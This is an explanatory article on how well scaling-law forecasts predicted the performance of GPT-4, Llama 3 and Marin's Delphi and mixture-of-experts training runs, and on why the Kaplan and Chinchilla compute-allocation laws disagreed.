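OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and split the rest into six buckets according to how well smaller models did on them. If the buckets were equal, each would contain about 25 problems, or 15% of HumanEval. The third-easiest bucket has 23 problems, or 14%, according to the title of the one published plot. In the table, the other five are assumed to be equal in size.

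| Part of HumanEval | Problems | Share | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-easiest bucket | 23 | 14% | Plot, with GPT-4 on the fitted line |
| Easiest bucket | about 25 | 15% | GPT-4 did worse than forecast; no size given |
| Other four buckets | about 101 | 62% | Forecasts did "almost as well"; no plots |
| Hardest problems | 15 | 9% | None |

Readers therefore have only one sentence to rely on for about three-quarters of the benchmark. The hardest problems are few, but the headline score could differ by up to 9 points depending on whether GPT-4 solved none or all of them.

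OpenAI describes the third-easiest bucket as one where it could accurately estimate the log pass rate for several smaller models. This is a good reason to plot it instead of the hardest bucket, but a weaker reason to choose it over the two easier ones, since small models solve easier problems more often and their pass rates should be at least as easy to measure. The forecast was also least accurate on the easiest bucket.

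That miss has at least two plausible explanations. First, the formula has no constant to allow for flawed problems. If a few easy problems have ambiguous wording or faulty tests, a model's pass rate on them may stall at, say, 95%, while the forecast continues towards 100%. Second, the easiest bucket probably includes some problems on which the small models happened to do unusually well. If OpenAI used the same results to sort the problems and fit the curve, the curve would overstate the small models' ability, and a larger model without their luck would fall short of the forecast. OpenAI doesn't explain the miss or give enough detail to choose between these explanations.

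GPT-4 may also have memorised some answers, because 25% of HumanEval was in its training data. The effect on the headline score seems small, since OpenAI reports 65.58% on the remaining problems. OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 23 plotted problems were in the training data. A few would probably not change the result much, because raising one problem's pass rate from 50% to 100% in a bucket of 23 increases the typical pass rate by only about 3% of its value.

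### What can outsiders check?

OpenAI published very little about its predictions beyond the two plots. It gave no fitted constants, no numerical errors, no plots for the other five buckets and no copy of the registered predictions. It also withheld GPT-4's size, training compute, architecture and dataset, citing competition and the safety implications of large models. The plots give compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so they show how far OpenAI extrapolated but not how much compute the ladder runs used.

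However, a fraction is enough to refit the curves. Someone could recover the points from the images, as Czech and colleagues did with Meta's figure for Llama 3, and calculate how far GPT-4 is from the line. This would be more precise than judging the plot by eye, at least for the 23 problems and the internal codebase. It couldn't show when OpenAI made the forecasts or how the other buckets turned out.

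The coding plot is also hard to judge by eye. Its vertical axis runs from 0 to 5, so a gap of 1% of its height is 0.05, enough to turn a typical pass rate of 60% into 63%. That would still be a good forecast, but a gap of 3% of the height, which might be visible, would turn 60% into 70%.

To its credit, OpenAI disclosed the 15 exclusions, the bucketing and the miss on the easiest bucket, none of which an outsider could have discovered. It formed the buckets from smaller models' results, so it didn't need GPT-4's results to group the problems. OpenAI writes that it registered its HumanEval predictions before training ended, using only information available before training began. If so, it couldn't have adjusted the fits to match the outcome.

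But OpenAI could still choose which forecasts to publish. It wrote at launch that it had spent six months aligning GPT-4, so the public first saw the forecasts long after the company could have compared them with the results. OpenAI claims only to have predicted "some aspects" of GPT-4's performance, and doesn't list any others it tried to predict.

OpenAI made fairly modest claims in its launch post. It said it could now predict loss accurately but was only "starting to develop" methods for predicting more interpretable measures. It also argued that forecasting abilities is an important part of safety and gets too little attention. In the technical report, OpenAI said it planned to register forecasts for various abilities before future large runs began. Its description of the HumanEval forecast doesn't guarantee that it was registered that early.

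### Tests of the law on other models

Outside researchers have mostly accepted the GPT-4 result as a success and tested whether the same kind of law works elsewhere. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) credits OpenAI with pioneering this kind of forecast and adapts its formula to two math benchmarks, GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems), using the openly available Pythia models.

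Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the formula to checkpoints of models with 14 million parameters or more, and predicted the pass rate of the fully trained 12-billion-parameter model. They added larger and larger checkpoints to the fit to see how far the formula could extrapolate. On GSM8K, with one attempt per problem, the forecasts became reliable only when the largest checkpoint was within about a factor of 100 of the target's compute. The error then levelled off at about 10% of the negative log pass rate, which means a forecast of 17% or 23% for a model with a true pass rate of 20%. The researchers call the compute law "brittle" and put its reliable range at one to two orders of magnitude, compared with OpenAI's three.

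This is a reason to doubt that the formula works automatically, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's forecast was wrong. Pythia's developers didn't design the models for this purpose, and many of the checkpoints came from partway through training, when the learning rate was still high. Schaeffer and colleagues also used a random sample of 128 problems from each benchmark, without sorting them by difficulty. They suggest that future work isolate how much OpenAI's selection and sorting of problems helped. Such experiments are expensive. Sampling enough answers for GSM8K alone took them at least 81,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips, or more than $112,000 of computing time.

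Their formula also differs from OpenAI's because they take the logarithm of the average pass rate instead of averaging the logarithms, and they add an irreducible constant. With one attempt per GSM8K problem, the fitted constant was about 2, which implies that no amount of compute would raise the pass rate above roughly 14%. GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, although it used a different recipe, could reason step by step and had seen part of the benchmark's training set. Fitting the constant to weak models can evidently make the predicted ceiling much too low, though omitting it can make the ceiling too high.

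The most direct evidence on HumanEval comes from Apple. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 17 billion parameters on a mixture of web text, code and mathematics. They fitted the law −log(Q) = A/C^α, where Q is the benchmark's average pass rate. The formula has the same form as OpenAI's, with no added constant, but it predicts the headline score. The average is zero only if a model fails every problem, so the hardest problems don't have to be excluded to avoid taking the log of zero.

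They fitted the law to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, leaving out any that scored less than 5 points above chance, and used it to predict the scores of larger, held-out runs. Its average error on HumanEval was 1.7 percentage points, compared with 2.9 for a more flexible curve that allows the trend to bend once. On LBPP, another coding benchmark, the law's error was 1.5 points, but its error relative to the scores was 13%, compared with 5% on HumanEval. The flexible curve did better than the law on LBPP.

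So a law of this shape can predict a coding score when the developer controls the recipe. But the largest held-out run in Krajewski and colleagues' test used only 6.7 times the compute at the top of the fitted range, while OpenAI extrapolated by a factor of 1,000. None of these tests reproduces OpenAI's forecast across so large a gap in compute, even for an easy bucket.

### Hindsight Neglect

OpenAI also gave an example of an ability that is hard to predict, a task called Hindsight Neglect. It was one of the winners of the Inverse Scaling Prize, a competition to find tasks on which models get worse as their compute increases. The task asks whether a person was right to take a bet, given the odds, in cases where a good bet lost or a bad bet won. A model that judges the decision by its result gets the answer wrong.

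OpenAI compared five of its models, from the small ada up to GPT-4. Performance declined across the earlier models but improved with GPT-4, so anyone who had extended the earlier trend would have predicted that GPT-4 would do worse than its predecessors. OpenAI published no forecast for this task, and the five models weren't a series of sizes trained with a single recipe, so this isn't a failed forecast in the same sense as the miss on the easiest HumanEval bucket. It is still a serious problem for the method, because the pass-rate law can only describe improvement when α and k are both positive. A more flexible formula could describe a decline followed by a recovery, but forecasters couldn't tell from the declining part alone where the recovery starts, or whether there is one.

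A benchmark score can improve smoothly overall while performance on some of its problems gets worse. OpenAI notes that this may occasionally happen with individual HumanEval problems as models scale. Averaging over a couple of dozen problems hides most of these declines, which makes the average easier to forecast, but forecasters can't tell from it which problems the larger model will solve.

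## How did Meta forecast Llama 3's benchmark score?

Meta forecast Llama 3's benchmark score in two steps, whereas OpenAI predicted GPT-4's coding pass rate directly from compute. Meta first predicted the probability that its largest model would give to correct answers, then converted that prediction into a score. The benchmark was ARC Challenge, a set of about 1,200 multiple-choice science questions from school exams. Meta reports that the forecast was "quite accurate" and slightly too low. The forecast was a success, but the model got 96% of the questions right, and it's hard to be far off when a score is so close to 100%.

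### The two stages

Meta says it needed a new method because existing scaling laws usually predict loss instead of benchmark scores, and can be noisy since developers fit them to runs with small compute budgets. Predicting answer log-likelihood first also captures improvements in small models that their accuracy doesn't yet show.

The ladder covered ten compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOPs, with models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters. Meta used the parabola method to find the compute-optimal model at each budget. Stage one uses only these compute-optimal models, so it has at most ten points. (The compute axis of Meta's plot is labelled from 10²⁰ upwards, so the fit may leave out the smallest budgets.)

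Meta describes the fit as linear. Since the plot has a logarithmic compute axis, this presumably means that every tenfold increase in compute improves the result by the same amount:

x = a − b·log₁₀(C)

Here x is the answer's negative log-likelihood per character, averaged over the benchmark, so lower is better. The values of a and b come from the fit.

Stage two converts x into accuracy with an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid). Meta doesn't publish its equation, but a standard version is

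accuracy = g + (u − g)/(1 + e^((x − m)/s))

where g is the score from guessing, u is the highest score the curve can reach, m is the value of x halfway up, and s sets how gradual the climb is. Meta fitted its curve to the ladder models and the older Llama 2 models together.

Llama 2 and Llama 3 use different tokenizers, which is a good reason to measure log-likelihood per character. On a sample of English text, Llama 2's tokens average 3.17 characters and Llama 3's average 3.94. If a Llama 2 model and a Llama 3 model gave an answer the same probability, their log-likelihoods per token would differ by about a quarter, but their log-likelihoods per character would be equal.

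### One question through both stages

Suppose a question asks which gas plants absorb during photosynthesis. The correct answer, "carbon dioxide", has 14 characters. In this invented example, a model trained with 10²⁰ FLOPs gives those words a probability of 1%. The natural logarithm of 0.01 is −4.61, so x is 4.61/14, or 0.329. Models trained with 10 and 100 times the compute give the correct answer probabilities of 2% and 4%.

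Each tenfold increase in compute lowers x by about 0.050. The flagship used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, 3.58 orders of magnitude more compute than the last ladder run, so stage one predicts an x of 0.053. This corresponds to a probability of 48%.

For stage two, we assume the question is typical, so its x equals the benchmark average. We also assume the fitted S-curve has g = 25%, u = 100%, m = 0.20 and s = 0.05.

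| Training compute (FLOPs) | Probability of the answer | x | Benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 1% | 0.329 | 30% |
| 10²¹ | 2% | 0.279 | 38% |
| 10²² | 4% | 0.230 | 52% |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ (forecast) | 48% | 0.053 | 96% |

A probability of 48% can go with an accuracy of 96% because the correct answer only has to beat the other options, and much of the remaining probability belongs to phrases that aren't among them. (The values of x in Meta's plot are much higher, between about 1.2 and 1.4. Meta doesn't fully explain its normalization, so the example shouldn't be compared with the plot.)

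The straight line in stage one can't continue forever. At about 12 times the flagship's compute, it gives the correct answer a probability of 100%, and beyond that the probability would exceed 100%. A forecaster has to assume that the line doesn't bend before it reaches the target run's compute.

A more immediate problem with stage two is that the ladder models are all on the lower part of the S-curve. A forecaster might fit a curve that levels off at 80% instead of 100%, perhaps because some questions have faulty answer keys. That curve can pass exactly through the first and third ladder runs and miss the second by only half a percentage point. But it gives a forecast of 79% for the flagship, while the curve that levels off at 100% gives 96%. Ten small runs would help a little, but they would still add very little information about the top of the curve.

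This is where the Llama 2 models help. A single older model that scores 85% rules out the curve that stops at 80%.

### "Over four orders of magnitude"

Meta writes that its prediction "extrapolates over four orders of magnitude". The flagship's budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ is 3,800 times the largest ladder budget of 10²², a gap of 3.6 orders of magnitude. Rounding this to four is fair if "over" means "across", but the claim is wrong if it means "more than".

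More importantly, only stage one extrapolates this far. Stage two's largest model was the largest Llama 2 model, which used roughly 80 times the compute of the largest ladder run. The flagship used almost 50 times as much compute as that Llama 2 model, so stage two had to extrapolate only 1.7 orders of magnitude.

The gap in scores was also small. Meta's model card for Llama 3 8B lists ARC Challenge scores of 53.7%, 67.6% and 85.3% for the Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, with 25 solved examples in each prompt. Meta doesn't specify the test format behind the forecast plot, but if it was similar, stage two already included a model that scored within 11 points of the flagship.

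The forecast relied on Llama 2 models as well as the small runs. That doesn't make it invalid, since a developer that already has larger models should use them, and Meta discloses that it did. But a company training its first large model would have no equivalent of Llama 2 and might have to guess where the S-curve levels off.

Using older models also requires assuming that models with the same answer log-likelihood have the same accuracy, even if they learned from different data. Meta could have tested this assumption with the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 models. Stage one doesn't apply to them, because Meta trained them on far more tokens than is compute-optimal, but stage two needs only their log-likelihoods. Their scores of 79.7% and 92.9% would have checked the upper half of the curve. Neither model is in the forecast plot's legend, which lists only the ladder models, the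 Llama 2 models, the prediction and the flagship.

### A score near the ceiling

Meta gives no numerical error for the forecast. Elsewhere in the paper, it reports that the pre-trained flagship model scored 96.1% on ARC Challenge, with a 95% confidence interval of ±1.1 points. The interval reflects the limited number of questions, so a forecast one point too low would still fall within it.

An S-curve is steep in the middle and nearly flat at the top, so errors in stage one have little effect on the predicted accuracy of a model that does very well. If the fitted slope in stage one of the invented example were 10% too shallow, the predicted x would be 0.070 instead of 0.053, and the predicted accuracy would fall from 96.3% to 94.8%. In the middle of the curve, an error of the same size in x would change the accuracy by more than 6 points. Even if the slope in the example were 30% too shallow,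 the forecast would be 90%, which many readers would consider close.

The error looks larger if one counts wrong answers. A forecast of 94.8% implies that the model gets 5.2% of questions wrong, about 40% more than the 3.7% implied by 96.3%. That could be a substantial miss for someone who cares about how often a model fails.

A guess can also come close without a scaling law. The model card gives Llama 3 70B a score of 93.0%. If the flagship were assumed to do better, its score would fall between 93% and 100%, and the midpoint of that range, 96.5%, is 0.4 points from the actual result. A guess that the flagship would equal GPT-4, which Meta lists at 96.3%, misses by 0.2 points. These baselines are easy to pick in hindsight, and the 70-billion-parameter result wasn't available before the flagship's training began. Still, a forecast of a score near 100% must be very accurate to prove much,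 and Meta doesn't give the number readers need to judge this one.

A benchmark on which the flagship scored lower would have been a better test of Meta's forecasting than ARC Challenge. In April 2024, when it announced the smaller models and the flagship was still in training, Meta (2024) wrote that scaling laws let it predict its largest models' performance on key tasks before training them. Its example was HumanEval. The pre-trained flagship later scored 61.0% on HumanEval, far enough from both 0% and 100% for a bad forecast to be obvious. But the Llama 3 paper contains no HumanEval forecast, and it plots a forecast only for ARC Challenge.

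Meta also doesn't give a date for the plotted forecast or mention registering it. It writes that the analysis "enables" a prediction before pre-training begins. OpenAI, by contrast, reported when it made its GPT-4 forecasts. Meta may well have made this one in advance, but readers can't rule out that it chose the benchmark, or the form of the curve, after seeing the flagship's score.

### What changed during the run

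A scaling law applies to one training recipe, and Meta changed the flagship model's recipe during training. It increased the share of non-English text and mathematics, added more recent web pages and cut back on data it had found to be lower quality. Near the end, Meta trained the model on about 800 billion tokens of long sequences to extend its context window from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens.

Then came annealing, a final phase in which Meta lowered the learning rate to zero and used more data of very high quality. It averaged several checkpoints from this phase to make the finished model. (Meta gives the length of the phase as 40 million tokens. With 16 million tokens per batch, that would be fewer than three updates, so this may be a misprint for 40 billion, the length of its annealing experiments on the 8-billion-parameter model.)

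The learning-rate schedules differed too. In the ladder runs, the learning rate fell to 10% of its peak, while the flagship's was set to fall to 1%, even before annealing took it to zero. The flagship probably benefited from this further decay.

Meta made several of these changes to improve benchmark results, so they would tend to push the flagship's score above the forecast, which is where it landed. The two-stage method might have been almost exactly right for the original recipe, with the changes adding a little. Or the forecast might have been too high for the original recipe, with the changes more than making up the difference. The final score is consistent with both explanations.

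The effect on ARC Challenge may have been small. More non-English text seems unlikely to help much with science questions in English. Meta also tried annealing on the training sets of two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH. This improved the 8-billion-parameter model's results by 24.0% on GSM8K and 6.4% on MATH, but the gains for the flagship were negligible. Meta kept such training sets out of the real annealing data. It reports no similar experiment for ARC Challenge.

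Benchmark questions in the training data could also affect the result. Meta estimates that overlap with its training data raised the flagship's score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, by 14.3 points. Its table of these estimates omits ARC Challenge. If some ARC Challenge questions were in the data, the flagship could have memorised more of them than the ladder models, because it was much larger and trained for longer.

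Meta could have reduced the uncertainty by putting a few ladder runs through the same sequence of changes, but only after it had made those changes. It discovered during the run that some of its data was poor, so a forecast made beforehand could not have included the decisions that followed. This problem affects any long training run that the developer keeps trying to improve.

### The choice of model size

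Meta used the same ladder to decide how large the flagship should be. It fitted a power law, D = A·C^α, to the best number of training tokens, D, at each compute budget, C. Extended to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, the fit suggested a model with 402 billion parameters trained on 16.55 trillion tokens. Meta trained one with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens.

This forecast is very sensitive to the exponent. In the text, Meta gives α as 0.53 and A as 0.29, which imply 10.5 trillion tokens and a model of about 600 billion parameters. The label on Meta's plot has more precise values, 0.537 and 0.299, which imply 16.3 trillion tokens. Nearly all of the difference comes from the extra 0.007 in the exponent.

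Czech and colleagues' direct fit puts the best number of tokens near 10 trillion, which happens to be close to the answer from the rounded constants. When they filtered out budgets with off-centre or barely curved data, the parabola method gave nearly the same answer as the direct fit. This suggests that the placement of the ladder runs caused most of the disagreement. They estimate that the wasted compute cost $1.4 million, with a 90% interval from $412,000 to $2.9 million.

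Meta never tested the recommended model size, because it didn't train a model of a different size with the same compute. The ARC Challenge result doesn't test it either, since a high score for a 405-billion-parameter model doesn't show what a 600-billion-parameter model would have scored. Hoffmann and colleagues had a better test of their recommendation, because they could compare Chinchilla with Gopher. They also extrapolated by a factor of only about 190.

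A rival run would have been very expensive and might not have settled the question. Meta observed that the fixed-compute curves become flatter around the minimum as the budget grows, so moderate changes in size should hardly affect performance. Meta gave this as its reason for accepting 405 billion parameters instead of exactly 402 billion. If Czech and colleagues are right, even a model with about 600 billion parameters would have had a loss only about 0.1% lower than the flagship's.

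## How accurate are the loss forecasts that outsiders can check?

Marin, the open project that trained the Delphi models, has reported the accuracy of three of its loss forecasts, all for runs of about 10²³ FLOPs. The forecast for the largest Delphi model was within 0.2% of the final loss, and the other two, for models of a different design, were within 1%. Choshen and colleagues found that about 4% was the best error to expect when forecasting from existing models, so ladders built for forecasting seem to help a lot.

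### The Delphi recipe

Delphi's recipe is a set of rules that turns a compute budget into a full list of settings for a run. The design follows Qwen 3, an openly released family of models, and the training data mixes web text, code and mathematics from public sources. The ladder runs range from 3 × 10¹⁸ to about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, and Marin held out the runs at 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³.

The table compares one of the runs at the top of the ladder with the target run. Details of the first come from Marin Community, and details of the target run come from Marin's *About Delphi*.

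| | Ladder run | Target run |
|---|---|---|
| Compute (FLOPs) | 3 × 10²⁰ | 10²³ |
| Parameters | 6.7 billion | 25.0 billion |
| Training tokens | 7.0 billion | 628 billion |
| Tokens per parameter | 1 | 25 |
| Layers | 33 | 51 |
| Width | 3,328 | 5,376 |
| Tokens per update | 131,000 | 8.4 million |
| Updates | 53,131 | 74,883 |

This ladder run is far from the best use of its compute budget. It has one token per parameter, which puts it on the right-hand side of its fixed-compute curve. At the target run's ratio of 25 tokens per parameter, the same compute would train a model of about 1.4 billion parameters.

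Some things grow by a simple rule. Both models have slightly more than 100 units of width for each layer, for example. The learning rate is harder, because its best value depends on the length of the run as well as the size of the model. Marin multiplies it by (T₀/T)^0.3, where T is the number of training tokens and T₀ is 2.5 billion. This correction alone cuts the rate to 74% of its reference value for the ladder run and to 19% for the target run. (Other parts of the rule deal with changes such as model size.)

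The recipe also does without weight decay, which developers normally use to shrink a model's parameters slightly at every update. Delphi's optimizer, AdamH, makes this unnecessary by holding the overall size of each weight matrix at its starting value. Developers therefore don't have to guess the best strength of weight decay for a run 300 times larger.

Every run also has its own complete learning-rate schedule. The rate rises for the first 10% of the updates, stays level, and falls to zero over the last 20%. This avoids the inflated mid-run losses that Hoffmann and colleagues warned about.

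### How good is an error of 0.2%?

Marin's Delphi ladder covers two orders of magnitude of compute, and the forecast extrapolates another two and a half. OpenAI's ladder for GPT-4 covered about six orders of magnitude, and the forecast extrapolated another four. Marin therefore extrapolated less far in total, but further in proportion to its ladder.

Loss doesn't change much over this range, so even a poor forecast can have a small percentage error. In the invented example used earlier to explain curve fitting, the loss falls by 13% when compute rises 300-fold from the largest ladder run, so a forecast of no improvement would be about 15% too high. Compared with that, an error of 0.2% is excellent and an error of 1% is good.

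The forecast for the largest run may also have been more accurate than Marin's forecasts usually are. *Meta Models* reports that the Delphi team's forecast had an average error of 0.0182 nats over the seven large runs. That is between 0.6% and 0.9% if those runs had losses between 2 and 3 nats, which is typical for models like these. The two calculations may differ in some detail, but the forecast for the largest run seems to have been one of the closer ones. An error of just under 1% is probably a safer guide to the method's accuracy.

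A run's loss also depends on its random seed, so even a perfect forecast of the average loss would miss individual runs by some amount. If the standard deviation between seeds is 0.3%, a perfect forecast would land within 0.2% only about half the time, and Marin's result would be partly luck. If the standard deviation is 0.1%, a perfect forecast would land within 0.2% about 95% of the time, and a worse one would often miss by more than that.

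Marin Community's model cards mention several seeds for the held-out runs but don't give the spread between them. Anyone can calculate it, because Marin has released the models. Marin has also released the recipe's code, scripts that rebuild the training mixture, and the data behind every plot, with a link to the training log for each point. *Ambiguous Fits* and *Meta Models* could reanalyse the suite because of these releases, which outsiders don't have for GPT-4.

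### What Marin registered

The cards describe the Delphi forecast as pre-registered but don't give the predicted loss or a registration date, and they refer readers to a blog post for the fit. A reader who has only the cards must trust Marin about when the forecast was made, much as with OpenAI. Unlike with OpenAI, though, a reader can refit the curve and check whether the small runs lead to the forecast.

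The cards also don't give the number of recipes that Marin tried first, but the forecast is still a fair test. A developer who tests fifty recipes on small runs and picks the one with the smoothest curve hasn't used any information about the target run. Choosing which large runs to report after seeing their results would be a problem, but Marin usually announces large runs at launch, which makes this difficult.

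Marin picked its recipe for its smooth curve, which limits how far the result applies to other developers. In *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, Dial (2026) describes wanting "an architecture that we have confidence will scale predictably". In one small test for that model, raising the learning rate of a single component by 20% increased the largest spike in its gradient (the signal that drives each update) from about 6 to about 60 times the median. Marin moved that component to a different optimizer. A developer who cared only about the final model's quality might have kept a less predictable recipe, and should expect larger forecast errors.

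### The mixture-of-experts forecasts

Marin's next test used a mixture-of-experts model. In this kind of model, many layers contain a large number of small networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The model can therefore have many more parameters than it uses on any one token. For these models, the N in the 6ND rule is the number of active parameters, the ones that a token passes through.

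The first such run had 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active, and a trillion training tokens. The rule puts its compute at 9.6 × 10²² FLOPs, almost the same as the largest Delphi run. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that Marin registered a forecast loss of 2.252 before launch and that the run finished with a lower loss. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Dial and Hall, 2026) puts the result within 1% of the forecast. Together, these statements place the final loss between about 2.23 and 2.252.

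Beating the forecast was good for the model, but a loss 0.02 below the forecast is as large a forecasting error as one 0.02 above it. Marin could have made sure of beating its forecast by registering a loss of 2.5. Teams that announce their loss forecasts in public have some reason to set them too high, since doing worse than forecast is embarrassing and doing better isn't. Nothing suggests that Marin did this, and a forecast within 1% of the actual loss leaves little room for it.

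The direction of the error matters to people who use the forecasts. If a forecast is too pessimistic, a company may turn down a run that would have been worth the money. For someone worried about dangerous abilities, a model that beats its forecast is more concerning than one that falls short. If the 129-billion-parameter run beat its forecast by the full 1%, it reached the loss forecast for a run with roughly three-quarters more compute.

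Marin couldn't have reused Delphi's curve for this run. Hall reports that Delphi's recipe would in theory have needed about 6.7 times as much compute as the new one to reach the same loss. (In practice, the factor was 3.6 on the chips that Marin used.) In the invented example, a 6.7-fold difference in compute changes the loss by about 3%, so a forecast from the old recipe could easily have had several times the error that Marin reports.

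The other run, Snowball, had 67 billion parameters, of which only 2 billion were active. It trained on 10 trillion tokens and used about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOPs. Snowball was heavily overtrained, meaning that Marin gave it far more text than would be compute-optimal. It saw 5,000 tokens per active parameter, compared with about 60 for the first run. Developers overtrain small models because they are cheaper to run after training. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) reports that Snowball beat an older Marin model with 32 billion parameters, using a tenth of the compute.

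Dial writes that Snowball also finished within 1% of its loss target. This is impressive because Marin changed the data mixture during the run and extended the context from 8,000 to 65,000 tokens. Those changes also make the result harder to interpret, because if the target didn't allow for them, they may have cancelled out some other error. The losses of the two runs can't be compared with each other, because Snowball's data contained more code, which is easier to predict than prose.

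Neither mixture-of-experts run had loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in loss that can ruin a run, but Marin's older 32-billion-parameter model did. Hall recalls choosing that model's settings hastily and then having to change the architecture partway through. Even a well-fitted curve would have been of little use for forecasting that run.

### A forecast for a larger run

In August 2026 Marin started training a mixture-of-experts model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, on 18 trillion tokens. The run took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs by the 6ND rule, 25 times the compute of the largest Delphi run. It finished on 5 November.

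This forecast is the easiest of Marin's to verify. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) links to the prediction, which is in a public comment on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Marin used runs 300 times smaller to predict the loss on Paloma, a standard collection of held-out text from many sources. Outsiders could also watch the training loss live, so Marin couldn't have quietly dropped the forecast if the run had gone badly.

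But Open Athena, the non-profit that employs Marin's full-time engineers, describes the forecast as a lower bound on performance, because Marin planned to keep improving the model during training. This makes it a weaker prediction, since only a final loss above the forecast would count against it. A loss well below the forecast would count as a success, even though it might mean that the curve was wrong.

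Marin updated the data mixture, moved to a second phase with another mixture, and extended the context twice, from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens and then to 65,000. As with Llama 3, these changes make it harder to judge the forecast by the final result.

In early September, a few weeks into the run, Hall wrote that it was in line with the predictions and that, because of smooth scaling laws, "we know almost exactly what model we'll be getting". That claim is fair for the loss, if "almost exactly" can mean within 1%, but not necessarily for the model's skills.

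### Evidence from other tests

Registered forecasts of loss are rare, so backtests are useful evidence too. In 2024, researchers trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three datasets. They wanted a formula that would still work for overtrained models, and tested it by predicting the loss of two large runs, each from only experiments with 300 times less compute.

One target had 6.9 billion parameters and 138 billion training tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter, which is about compute-optimal. The other had 1.4 billion parameters and 900 billion tokens, or about 640 per parameter. The second is the more interesting test because the formula had to extrapolate to more tokens per parameter as well as to more compute. Delphi's recipe is for compute-optimal runs, so its forecast did not test the first kind of extrapolation. However, Delphi's target used 13 to 18 times as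 much compute as these two, and Marin registered its forecast.

The approach also seems to work outside language. Uslu, Nachman and Ré (2026) tried it in particle physics and predicted the results of later runs to within 1%, even though those runs used over 100 times more compute. That error isn't directly comparable with Marin's, because the irreducible share of the loss may differ.

*Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* uses the Delphi models for an easier task, predicting how a run will end from its own beginning. It fits a curve to the first part of a completed run's loss on mathematical text and extends the curve to the end. A developer could use this method to stop a bad run early, but not to decide whether to start one. The project reports the worst error as well as the average. Other forecasters would do well to copy this, because someone planning a single expensive run cares how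 large the error could be.

The table sets these results beside OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss. A dash marks a figure missing from the published summaries of a test.

| Target | Extrapolation factor | Error in loss | Evidence | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest Delphi run | about 300 | under 0.2% | Registered forecast, by Marin's account | Models, data, code, training logs |
| Marin's 129-billion-parameter run | – | under 1% (the run beat the forecast) | Forecast registered before launch | Predicted loss, record of the run |
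| Snowball | – | under 1% | Loss target | Record of the run |
| Delphi's seven large runs, in *Meta Models* | up to 333 | 0.0093 nats on average | Backtest | Delphi's models and data |
| Two runs predicted from the 104-model study | 300 | – | Backtest | Paper |
| Particle-physics runs | over 100 | under 1% | Prediction of later runs | Paper |
| GPT-4, on OpenAI's code | 10,000 | No figure given | Forecast made just after the run began, by OpenAI's account | One plot |

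The largest extrapolation in the table is also the hardest for outsiders to check. None of the others shows an error under 1% at an extrapolation factor much above 300. Li and Maddison extrapolated by a factor of up to 1,000 in their backtest with very small models, but the better of their two formulas had a typical error of about 2.5%.

### How far are these runs from the frontier?

Meta's largest Llama 3 model, released in 2024, used 380 times as much compute as the largest Delphi run. Marin's 535-billion-parameter run came closer, using about one-fifteenth as much as the Llama 3 model. A run of 10²⁶ FLOPs would use 1,000 times as much as Delphi's largest and 40 times as much as Marin's largest.

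A company that can afford a run of Llama 3's size can also afford ladder runs of 10²³ FLOPs. It would then have to extrapolate by a factor of 380, not much more than the 300 at which Marin succeeded. Extrapolating from Delphi's ladder instead, at 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, would involve a factor of about 127,000, and nothing in the public record supports that.

Marin's results can't establish that the curve keeps its shape near 10²⁶ FLOPs. Extrapolations that end at 10²³ and near 10²⁶ FLOPs may both span a factor of 300, but the second relies on the trend continuing through a range where no outsider has been able to test it. Larger runs may also need more data than the original mixture can supply.

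## Why do loss forecasts fail when they fail?

The best-known failure concerned how to divide compute between parameters and data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is compute, and the number of training tokens as C^0.27, so they advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues put both exponents at about 0.50. A developer with 1,000 times as much compute would train a model 155 times as large on 6.5 times as much text under the first law. Under the second, both would grow about 32-fold.

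Following the first law wasted compute. Extrapolated to Chinchilla's compute budget, it gives a model with about 800 billion parameters and only 120 billion training tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula predicts a loss of 2.02 for the larger model and 1.92 for Chinchilla. A developer who balanced parameters and tokens correctly could reach 2.02 with a tenth of the compute. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues write in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) that the first law influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. Chinchilla outperformed GPT-3 and a model with 530 billion parameters.

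### What went wrong in 2020

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the learning-rate schedule, but later work found larger causes. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, trace much of the disagreement to how the two groups counted parameters. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left the embeddings out of both model size and compute. In Hoffmann and colleagues' models, the full count is about

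N + 47,491·N^(1/3)

where N is the number of parameters outside the embeddings. If N is a million, the embeddings add another 4.7 million. If N is a billion, they add only 5%. Leaving them out therefore makes the smallest models look nearly six times smaller and cheaper than they are, while the largest hardly change. A line fitted to best size against compute then comes out too steep.

Pearce and Song checked this by training five tiny models, the largest with 4.6 million parameters. From the same runs, they got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

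Porian and colleagues did more than 900 training runs with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. They first imitated Kaplan and colleagues' setup and then corrected one thing at a time. The table gives the exponent for the best model size after each step, on two collections of web text.

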